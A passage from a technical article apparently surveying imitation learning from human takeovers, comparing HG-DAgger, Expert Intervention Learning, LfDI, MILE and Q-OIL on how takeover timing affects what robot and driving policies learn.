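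The bound that Luo and colleagues do prove avoids this problem by starting from ε, the learned policy's error on its own states. The learned policy then falls short of the best possible policy by at most the expert's own shortfall plus pε/(1 − γ). Here p is again the loss that triggers a takeover, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. The proof assumes that the novice has learned to minimize takeovers and that the expert is more likely than not to step in when an action would lose more than p. It doesn't show that labels from takeovers make ε small.

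In their experiments, the choice of labeled states may have mattered a great deal. With a near-perfect program as the expert for a simulated walking robot, HG-DAgger scored 54 when a large difference between the expert's and learner's actions triggered takeovers, and 113 when the expert took over at random with a probability of 85 percent. The reference expert's score is 100 on this scale. Random takeovers give a fairer sample of states, but at that rate they probably also give many more labels, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The difference was much smaller on the other two simulated tasks.

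### From the supervised car to the car alone

Several other theorems are about the human and the novice driving together. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) gives an upper bound on the risk of failure during training, based on how often the human acts unsafely, how often the human fails to take over when necessary, and how much freedom the human allows the novice. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) contains a similar result. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) bounds the shared system's total reward, both for a gate that compares actions and for one that compares their expected results. These bounds are useful while a human is there to take over, but they don't cover how the novice drives alone.

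A short argument connects the two situations. It isn't in any of these papers, but it adapts a step in the proof by Ross and colleagues, who separate the runs in which the expert never acts from all other runs.

1. Let the same novice drive twice from the same start, with the same gusts and bumps, once under supervision and once alone. Until the first takeover, the two cars do exactly the same thing.
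2. Let q be the fraction of supervised runs that contain a takeover. In all the other runs, the two cars have the same cost.
3. In a run with a takeover, the novice alone can at worst pay 1 at every step where the supervised car pays nothing. The difference is at most T.
4. On average, therefore, J(novice alone) ≤ J(novice with supervisor) + qT.

With q = 0.02 and T = 1,000, the novice's total cost when driving alone is at most 20 higher than the supervised system's. If the first takeover comes after 600 steps on average, the two cars can differ only in the remaining 400 steps, and the limit falls to 8. The limit on the increase in crash probability does not depend on the horizon. If 0.1 percent of supervised runs end in a crash, at most 2.1 percent of unsupervised runs do.

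In the lane-keeping example, suppose the human always takes over at 50 centimeters and keeps the car inside its lane. The supervised cost is then zero, so the novice alone spends at most 20 of 1,000 steps outside the lane on average. These steps could all come from 2 percent of runs in which the car is off the road from start to finish.

The argument doesn't require correct labels, a convex loss, a realizable expert or a small u. It applies equally to a cloned policy and one trained with HG-DAgger, because it concerns only how one tests a finished novice. So a low q isn't evidence that takeovers are better training data than demonstrations.

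A tester can estimate q by running one fixed policy repeatedly. If n independent runs contain no takeover, q is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, because a higher q would have produced a takeover more than 95 percent of the time. Showing that q is below 0.02 takes about 150 runs without a takeover, or a little over four hours of driving at ten steps a second. Reducing the limit qT from 20 steps to one takes 3,000 such runs, or 83 hours. Ten such runs show only that q is below 26 percent. If 150 runs contain three takeovers, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the true rate could still be about 5 percent.

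The guarantee assumes a fixed policy, but HG-DAgger changes the novice after every round, so clean runs by earlier novices don't count as evidence about the current one. Kelly and colleagues' algorithm does its last training step after the last supervised run. The novice it returns has never driven under supervision, so its q is unknown until somebody tests it.

### What a clean record leaves open

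A low q limits how often the novice leaves the permitted set, but the novice may still drive much worse than the expert while inside it. A car that drives down the middle of its lane at walking pace may never cause a takeover. If the cost includes lost time, the inequality still holds, but the supervised system's cost is already high, so a bound only qT above it doesn't ensure good driving.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe this problem exactly in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They represent each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, determined by how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. The policies with the fewest takeovers form one face of this solid. If the supervisor steps in whenever the policy departs from the expert's action, that face is a single point, the expert's own policy. If the supervisor prevents only one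 particular bad action, the face contains many policies, many of which may be useless. The result assumes that the chance of a takeover depends only on the current state and action.

They give the example of a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. A novice that learned only to avoid being stopped never went near the ground. HG-DAgger is less prone to this failure because its novice also copies demonstrations of the complete task. Pronovost and colleagues use a similar safeguard, a penalty for moving away from an initial policy. They prove that this doesn't increase the rate of takeovers, which is a weaker result than proving better performance at the task.

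A clean record is also less informative if the supervisor is inconsistent. The inequality with qT holds for any gate, even a supervisor who never intervenes, in which case q is zero and the supervised system is simply the novice. But q measures exits from the permitted set only if the supervisor responds to the same situation the same way every time. If the supervisor grows more trusting over an afternoon, q will fall even if the novice hasn't improved.

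Real supervisors don't seem to respond to the current state alone. In the 24 runs that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded, the novice's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. The takeovers differed in that progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. So a supervisor may stop a robot in a state where they would have let it continue if it had just arrived. This conflicts with the theorems of Liu and Luo, whose gates depend on the cost of the current action. The argument with q can allow for such supervisors if the permitted set consists of recent histories instead of single states, as long as the supervisor's rule stays the same.

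A tester can calculate how much missed exits weaken the test. If the supervisor overlooks a fraction κ of the runs in which the novice leaves the permitted set, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of such runs, after n clean runs, rises from about 3/n to about 3/(n(1 − κ)). With 150 clean runs and a supervisor who misses half of the exits, the limit is 4 percent instead of 2. To estimate κ, a tester could secretly mix in runs by an older, worse novice and count how often the supervisor reacts.

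## What breaks when labels come only near failures

A supervisor who reacts late also changes what the novice can learn. In an invented example, a car drifts from the center of its lane in steps of 0.25 meters, and the edge of the road is 1.5 meters from the center. On the way out, the car passes through five states, at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25 meters, and the next step takes it off the road. A state is the car's offset and heading together, so a car drifting outward is in a different state from one returning at the same offset.

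An expert who labels everything, as in DAgger, labels all five outward states. A human who takes over at the last moment labels only the outward state at 1.25 meters, and one who takes over at once labels only the one at 0.25 meters. Both also label states on the way back, but the car is heading inward in those. Suppose the novice learns to turn back in every labeled outward state, but each learned correction fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. In unlabeled outward states, the car keeps drifting.

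| Outward states with labels | Chance of leaving the road each time the car drifts | Usual farthest offset |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.00001 | 0.25 m |
| Only 1.25 m | 0.1 | 1.25 m |
| Only 0.25 m | 0.1 | 0.25 m |

With all five labels, the car leaves the road only if five corrections fail in a row, but with one label, wherever it is, a single failure is enough. If the car starts to drift ten times on a trip, its chance of leaving the road at least once is 65 percent with one label and 1 in 10,000 with all five.

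The early and late labels are equally risky in this calculation, but the car with the late label swings out to 1.25 meters every time it starts to drift. At that point a gust of wind could push it off the road even if the correction works. A test that counts takeovers wouldn't detect the swinging, because this supervisor tolerates it.

More rounds of training help only if the supervisor's timing changes. Once the novice usually turns back at 0.25 meters, a prompt supervisor can give it one more step before taking over. The supervisor then labels the remaining failures at 0.5 meters, and the chance of leaving the road falls to 0.01. A supervisor who always waits until 1.25 meters only collects more labels for that state, which may make the last correction more reliable but don't stop the car from swinging.

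A real network generalizes between states, which reduces the contrast. Suppose the label at 1.25 meters also makes the novice turn back 30 percent of the time at each of the four earlier outward states. Only 24 percent of the drifts then reach 1.25 meters, and the chance of leaving the road falls from 0.1 to 0.024. But generalization can also work against the correction, because a car at 0.25 meters looks much like a car at the center of the lane, where the ordinary demonstrations show the driver holding the wheel almost straight. The failures may not be independent either. If fog hides the lane markings, the novice may fail in all five states at once, and five labels would then be hardly better than one.

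### Recovering without avoiding

A novice can perfectly copy the expert's actions in every takeover and still need a takeover in every run. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Expert Intervention Learning* with a small task in which the novice first goes left or right. Right never causes a takeover. Left leads to a bad state, where the expert takes over and goes left again to get out. If training uses only the takeovers, a novice that starts left and then recovers has zero training error, and so does one that starts right, so the data don't favor the novice that avoids takeovers.

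HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations reduce this problem because they would have shown the expert going right. But a novice that still drifts after 10,000 demonstrated steps has failed to learn from them how to stay on course, and late takeovers give it no new examples of how to do so.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also saw something like the swinging car in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), where they trained a one-tenth-scale car to make a sharp right turn under a human supervisor. With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding after 223 steps of human control, but it kept weaving, and after 24 rounds its steering was almost twice as jerky as the human's. The researchers blame the training data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. The car had started from a very poor policy and a single demonstration, so it had few examples of smooth driving to balance them.

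### What a late takeover costs

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested the effect of takeover delay directly, using HG-DAgger and a simulated humanoid robot. A person can't steer such a robot, so a trained program served as the expert. At each step it compared the novice's action with its own, and it took over when the differences over a recent stretch added up to more than a set threshold. A higher threshold meant a later takeover. The datasets for the three levels of delay were of equal size:

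| Takeover delay | Score | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

The score was about 20 percent lower with high delay than with low delay, and the figure for early terminations, which count against the robot, was three times as high. The difference in score between low and high delay is well above the standard deviations, which range from 194 to 323, but the results for neighboring levels of delay overlap.

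Timing may not explain the whole difference. With a high threshold, the program also ignores small mistakes that never add up to a large error, so the late dataset probably covers different mistakes as well as later stages of the same ones. The test involves only one task and no human supervisors.

Late takeovers produce labels in unusual states, but Zhu and colleagues' results don't support the idea, which they mention, that delay acts as a form of noise that makes a policy more robust. With DART's noise, small deviations get labels because the expert stays in control, whereas those during a takeover delay get none. If random pushes moved an expert's car 0.25 or 0.5 meters off center, the expert's reaction would provide the labels that a late supervisor misses. A few late takeovers among many prompt ones might still be useful, since somebody has to show the novice what to do at 1.25 meters,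 but Zhu and colleagues didn't report a test of such a mixture.

Takeovers can also come too early. In an experiment in *TimelyDAgger*, a simulated robot had to open a drawer, grasp an object and put it down. The robot had learned the task with the object in other poses, so only the grasp was new. A program took over at one of six fixed moments and finished the task, and each retrained policy received the same number of the program's actions. After retraining, the robot succeeded 42 percent of the time when the program had taken over immediately and 78 percent when it had taken over at step 80.

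A program that takes over immediately uses many of its labels on opening the drawer, which the robot can already do. If a run has 200 steps and the grasp takes 40 of them, for example, the grasp makes up 20 percent of the labels after an immediate takeover and 33 percent after a takeover at step 80. The drawer experiment counts time from the start of the run and the humanoid experiment measures how much error the expert tolerates, but the results of both are consistent with the best time to take over being shortly before the mistake or right at it.

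*TimelyDAgger* also includes a broader comparison, in which a fixed rule replaced the human supervisor and started a takeover when it detected a failure. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot policy, training on these takeovers gave a lower success rate than training on complete demonstrations with the same number of expert actions. In one version of a cube-stacking task, the success rate was 29 percent with takeovers and 49 percent with demonstrations. In one picking task, however, it was 63 percent with takeovers and 0 percent with demonstrations.

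Human operators may do better than this rule. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), takeovers gave better results than additional full demonstrations across seven tasks, even when the operator decided when to return control. But operators sometimes kept control after the robot had recovered, which filled the data with states the policy could already handle. The paper's system returns control once the robot's state and the policy's next action are back within the range the demonstrations cover. It raised the average success rate by 49.1 percentage points after two rounds.

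*TimelyDAgger* proposes detecting badly timed takeovers from the expert's first few actions. If the expert immediately reverses the robot's last movement, the takeover probably came too late, and the system lowers its threshold for requesting help. If there is no reversal and the novice would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the takeover came too early, and the system raises the threshold. This adjustment improved success on both simulated tasks the researchers tested. It works for robot-gated methods, but in HG-DAgger, where the human decides when to take over, the same signs could only be used to inform the human that they had been late.

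### When people take over

Zhu and colleagues found that human experts supervising a car in a simple driving simulator didn't always step in at its first mistake. Sometimes they didn't react in time. At other times they saw the car making a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. The researchers had asked the experts to tolerate more as the novice improved, so the data don't show how late people would step in without such instructions.

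More experienced operators don't necessarily intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded runs, in which the robot eventually got stuck, and could help once per run by marking a point for it to drive to. People new to robotics stepped in significantly earlier than those with more experience, who waited until closer to failure. Jiang and colleagues explain that the more experienced people knew the robot well enough to let it try to solve the problem itself.

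Only five participants were in the most experienced group, and waiting does little harm when the worst outcome is a stuck robot. A driving instructor would probably wait less. Even so, the result is a concern for HG-DAgger, because the people who know the robot best may leave more of its mistakes unlabeled.

In an eight-person study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tended to follow stalled progress. They turned this into a simple rule that predicts a takeover when the robot has made too little progress over the last k steps. They measured progress with a trained reference policy's value function, which estimates how close the robot is to finishing.

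The rule based on stalled progress identified 61 percent of the takeovers in data not used to tune it, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the quality of the robot's latest action. But only 17.5 percent of its alarms coincided with a real takeover, compared with 11.4 percent for the action-based rule and 8.4 percent for random alarms. Stalled progress is therefore the better predictor, but it leaves much of the timing of takeovers unexplained.

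If people judge progress over several steps, a supervisor has to watch the robot for a while before they can tell that it isn't getting anywhere. By then, the mistake that caused the problem may have happened many steps earlier, and the states around it get no labels, however attentive the supervisor is.

To measure how good the corrections were, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish after a human's action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. The average was 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations and 3.16 for actions during takeovers. In 30.1 percent of the takeover segments, the robot ended farther from the goal than it began. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections.

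These figures may make people look worse than they are, because the reference policy's estimates may be less reliable when a person solves the task differently. A robot that has been stuck for a while is also harder to steer than one at the start of a demonstration, which would be another drawback of late takeovers.

### Using the steps before a takeover

The novice's steps just before a takeover aren't labeled with a correct action, but they are still informative because a human watched them and decided to step in. HG-DAgger discards these steps, and Intervention Weighted Regression trains the policy to imitate them along with the rest of the novice's driving.

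*Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a simple compromise used to train a prizewinning clothes-folding robot. The human's corrections get the highest weight in training. The training data also include the robot's own movements, but their weight falls to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. This keeps the robot from copying the movements that led to a failure, but doesn't train it to avoid them.

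Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and Choudhury's group, uses those steps as examples of what not to do. It gives each action in each state a score Q(s, a), where a higher score is worse, and the novice always picks the action with the lowest score. Training works as follows:

1. Let the novice drive until the human takes over, and record the takeover as well.
2. Mark the novice's last 15 steps before the takeover as bad and its earlier steps as good enough.
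3. Adjust Q so that good-enough steps score at most B and bad steps score more than B, where B is a fixed limit.
4. For each step of the takeover, also adjust Q so that the human's action scores lower than every alternative.
5. Add the new data to the old, retrain, and repeat.

Training can't always satisfy all these conditions, so it minimizes the total amount by which the scores violate them. For example, if B is 1, a good-enough step with a score of 3 adds a penalty of 2, and a bad step with the same score adds none.

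If a human takes over from the drifting car at 1.25 meters and the bad window covers the whole drift, all five outward steps get a high score. That gives the novice a training signal to steer differently, starting with the first step. But the data still don't identify the right action. If the novice has 64 possible maneuvers, as the model car did, the data rule out only one in each of these states.

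EIL has a guarantee similar to DAgger's. If the penalties are convex, at least one novice in the sequence has an average penalty of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches itself. The penalty covers leaving the good-enough region and failing to imitate the takeovers, rather than every disagreement with the expert. This goal is weaker than matching the expert everywhere, but it doesn't require the correct action in every state. Spencer and colleagues point out that a stop button would be enough to teach a novice to stay in the good-enough region.

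With EIL, the model car needed 311 steps of human control before it made the right turn without collisions. With HG-DAgger it needed only 223, but EIL's final steering was 38 percent less jerky. Plain cloning still collided after 24 full demonstrations. In simulation, EIL learned with fewer expert labels than the other methods.

All this assumes that the human takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region, which is a strong assumption. One reviewer of the conference paper by Spencer and colleagues wrote that real people probably wouldn't do this, because they are inconsistent and their standards change. Another asked what would happen if the bad window had the wrong length. Spencer and colleagues had chosen 15 steps because the car's controller plans that far ahead, which is usually much longer than a person's reaction time. They write that a badly chosen window gradually reduces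 EIL's performance to about that of HG-DAgger.

Their own experiments show that the supervisor's behavior affects how well the novice learns. In simulation, they varied how much the expert tolerated before taking over, and the novice learned best at a moderate level. An expert who took over too early prevented the novice from making mistakes it could learn from, and one who waited very long hardly taught it anything. In a racing game, where the expert was a network that often rated similar-looking images very differently, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

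### Ranking whole stretches of driving

A fixed window can harm training when the human takes over late. Suppose the human takes over at 1.25 meters but the window covers only the last two steps. EIL then marks the steps at 1.0 and 1.25 meters as bad, but marks the steps at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 meters, where the drift began, as good enough. A longer window would include the whole drift, but it would also penalize good driving from before the mistake.

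Zhu and colleagues ran into both problems when they tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. EIL did poorly when they marked everything within 30 steps of a takeover as bad, and also when they marked everything outside the bad window as good. They concluded that the 30 steps contain both good and bad driving, and eventually marked only steps outside the 30-step window as good.

Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), doesn't decide in advance which steps were bad. It learns a cost c(s, a) for each action by comparing whole stretches of driving:

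1. Collect takeovers as in HG-DAgger. For each one, ask the human how late it was on a scale from 1 to 4. Level 1 is a minor mistake, level 2 a serious one that would lead to a crash within ten steps, level 3 an emergency, and level 4 a crash that has already happened or that the human can't prevent.
2. Cut the novice's driving into stretches of equal length. Pair a stretch that ended in a takeover with one that didn't.
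3. Rank the stretch with the takeover as worse if its level is at least as high as the supervisor's level during the other stretch.
4. Train c so that the stretch ranked as worse has the higher total cost.
5. Train the final novice to copy the human wherever there are labels and to choose actions with a low cost in all states.

The levels in step 3 prevent false conclusions about which stretch was worse. If a relaxed supervisor at level 3 took over during one stretch and a stricter one at level 2 let another pass, the first stretch was almost certainly worse. But if a strict supervisor at level 1 took over during the first stretch and a relaxed one at level 3 let the second pass, either could be worse, so LfDI doesn't use the pair.

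For step 4, LfDI converts the total costs A and B of two stretches into the probability that the first is worse:

e^A / (e^A + e^B).

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88 percent. Training raises this probability for the stretches that ended in takeovers. Because only the totals matter, training doesn't automatically assign a high penalty to any particular step. If 20 of the 30 steps before a takeover also occur in many harmless stretches, a high penalty for those steps would raise the totals of the harmless stretches too. Training therefore tends to move the penalty to the other ten steps.

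The rankings alone don't determine the cost function c well enough, so Zhu and colleagues add random errors to the human's actions and train c to match the size of each error. This makes c increase with distance from the human's action. Without this step, 99 percent of test runs in the highway task ended in a collision or similar failure.

LfDI searches the steps before the takeover to find the mistake. The predictive method of Cai and colleagues instead applies the human's correction to states the novice would have reached next. If the human takes over late, those predicted states cover more of the emergency but none of the drift that caused it.

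Human experts supervised three driving tasks in the simulator. In the highway task, the car had to get as far as possible in heavy traffic. In the other two, it had to get through a roundabout or make a left turn across traffic at an intersection. A run failed if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The distances are in the simulator's own units:

| | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
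|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, distance | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway, failed runs | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61.2% | 61.0% | 72.2% |
| Roundabout, failed runs | 36.2% | 29.9% | 23.6% |
| Intersection, completed | 52.0% | 48.1% | 51.3% |
| Intersection, failed runs | 44.9% | 43.8% | 39.9% |

On the highway, the LfDI car drove much farther at a slightly lower speed. The EIL car was the fastest but failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL rewards states that aren't followed by a takeover within its window. When takeovers come late, these states include the beginnings of serious mistakes, so the learned score is too optimistic. The highway result contradicts the claim that a bad window only brings EIL down to the level of HG-DAgger. In the roundabout, though, EIL failed less often than HG-DAgger, so late takeovers don't always make it the worse method.

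LfDI's gains were small at the intersection. It completed the turn about as often as HG-DAgger, and its failure rate was only 5 points lower, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points for each method. The other simulated cars often crash into each other there and block the road, so even an expert can't always complete the turn. The highway also had the most training data, more than 2,200 takeovers, while the roundabout had about 800 and the intersection about 1,000.

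Some of LfDI's highway result comes from extra runs that nobody supervised, in which every crash automatically counts as level 4. Without these runs, the car covered a distance of 833 and failed half the time, which is still much better than HG-DAgger. The supervisors' ratings also matter. When the researchers replaced these ratings with the levels they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the distance fell to 706 and the failure rate rose to 58 percent.

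In the humanoid test, collecting prompt data worked better than repairing late data. With 150 late takeovers, LfDI scored 3,863 and HG-DAgger, a simpler method, scored 3,344, but HG-DAgger scored 4,165 with low-delay data. LfDI therefore recovered a little over 60 percent of the points HG-DAgger lost to the delay. LfDI's lead over a baseline that learned from direct comparisons of driving segments was only 124 points, small next to standard deviations of more than 300.

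### Modeling the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a model of the human's decision to learn from every step, including those without a takeover. In the model, the human compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do. Let D be how much better they think their own action is, and c the effort of stepping in. The probability of a takeover is

Φ(D − c),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts any number into a probability. With c = 1, the human takes over 16 percent of the time if the two actions are equally good and 84 percent of the time if D = 2.

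MILE jointly trains the robot's policy, which also stands in for the human's policy in the formula, and a second network that predicts what the human expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both until the predicted takeovers match the recorded ones, so a step without a takeover counts as evidence that the action the human expected was good enough. The policy also learns to copy the human's actions.

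With MILE, a real robot arm that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three runs each. HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods barely improved. MILE also did well in simulation, but Korkmaz and Bıyık generated the simulated takeovers with their own model, which gave MILE an advantage. In a study with ten people, the model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained on the earlier rounds.

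MILE assumes that the human is a reasonably good expert, knows what the robot is about to do and decides from the current state alone. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may misjudge the robot or wait for it to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. If they wait, MILE wrongly counts each step of the delay as approval, as EIL does.

Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, relies less on the human's judgment. The robot learns by trial and error and earns a task reward only when it completes the task. Each step of a takeover also earns a small bonus, which encourages the robot to explore the kinds of actions the human chose. A weak imitation term pulls the policy toward the corrections. As takeovers become rarer, the task reward comes to outweigh the bonus, so the robot can eventually drop a correction that doesn't help.

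The bonus could easily teach the robot to value the mistakes that cause takeovers, because trial-and-error learning normally passes the value of a reward back to the steps that led to it. Q-OIL therefore keeps two value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the policy. The other includes only the task reward and is used to calculate the value of future states, so the bonus counts only for actions during the takeover. In a small grid task, a version with a single estimate assigned high values to every state it had visited and got stuck.

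Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q-OIL to improve a large robot policy on two tasks for a pair of arms, and compared it with the same method without the bonus. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 test runs with Q-OIL and in none without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 runs with Q-OIL and in 3 of 10 without the bonus. People also controlled the robot for fewer of the training steps with Q-OIL, 18.1 percent instead of 25.2 percent in the backpack task and 10.7 percent instead of 23.8 percent in the coffee task.

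When the simulated supervisor was perfect, most of the methods reached high success rates, so Q-OIL mainly helps when corrections are poor. It needs a reliable signal of success and a robot that can fail many times while it learns. In the real-robot experiments, a person also reset the scene by hand after each run. These conditions are workable for a tabletop robot but not for a car in traffic.
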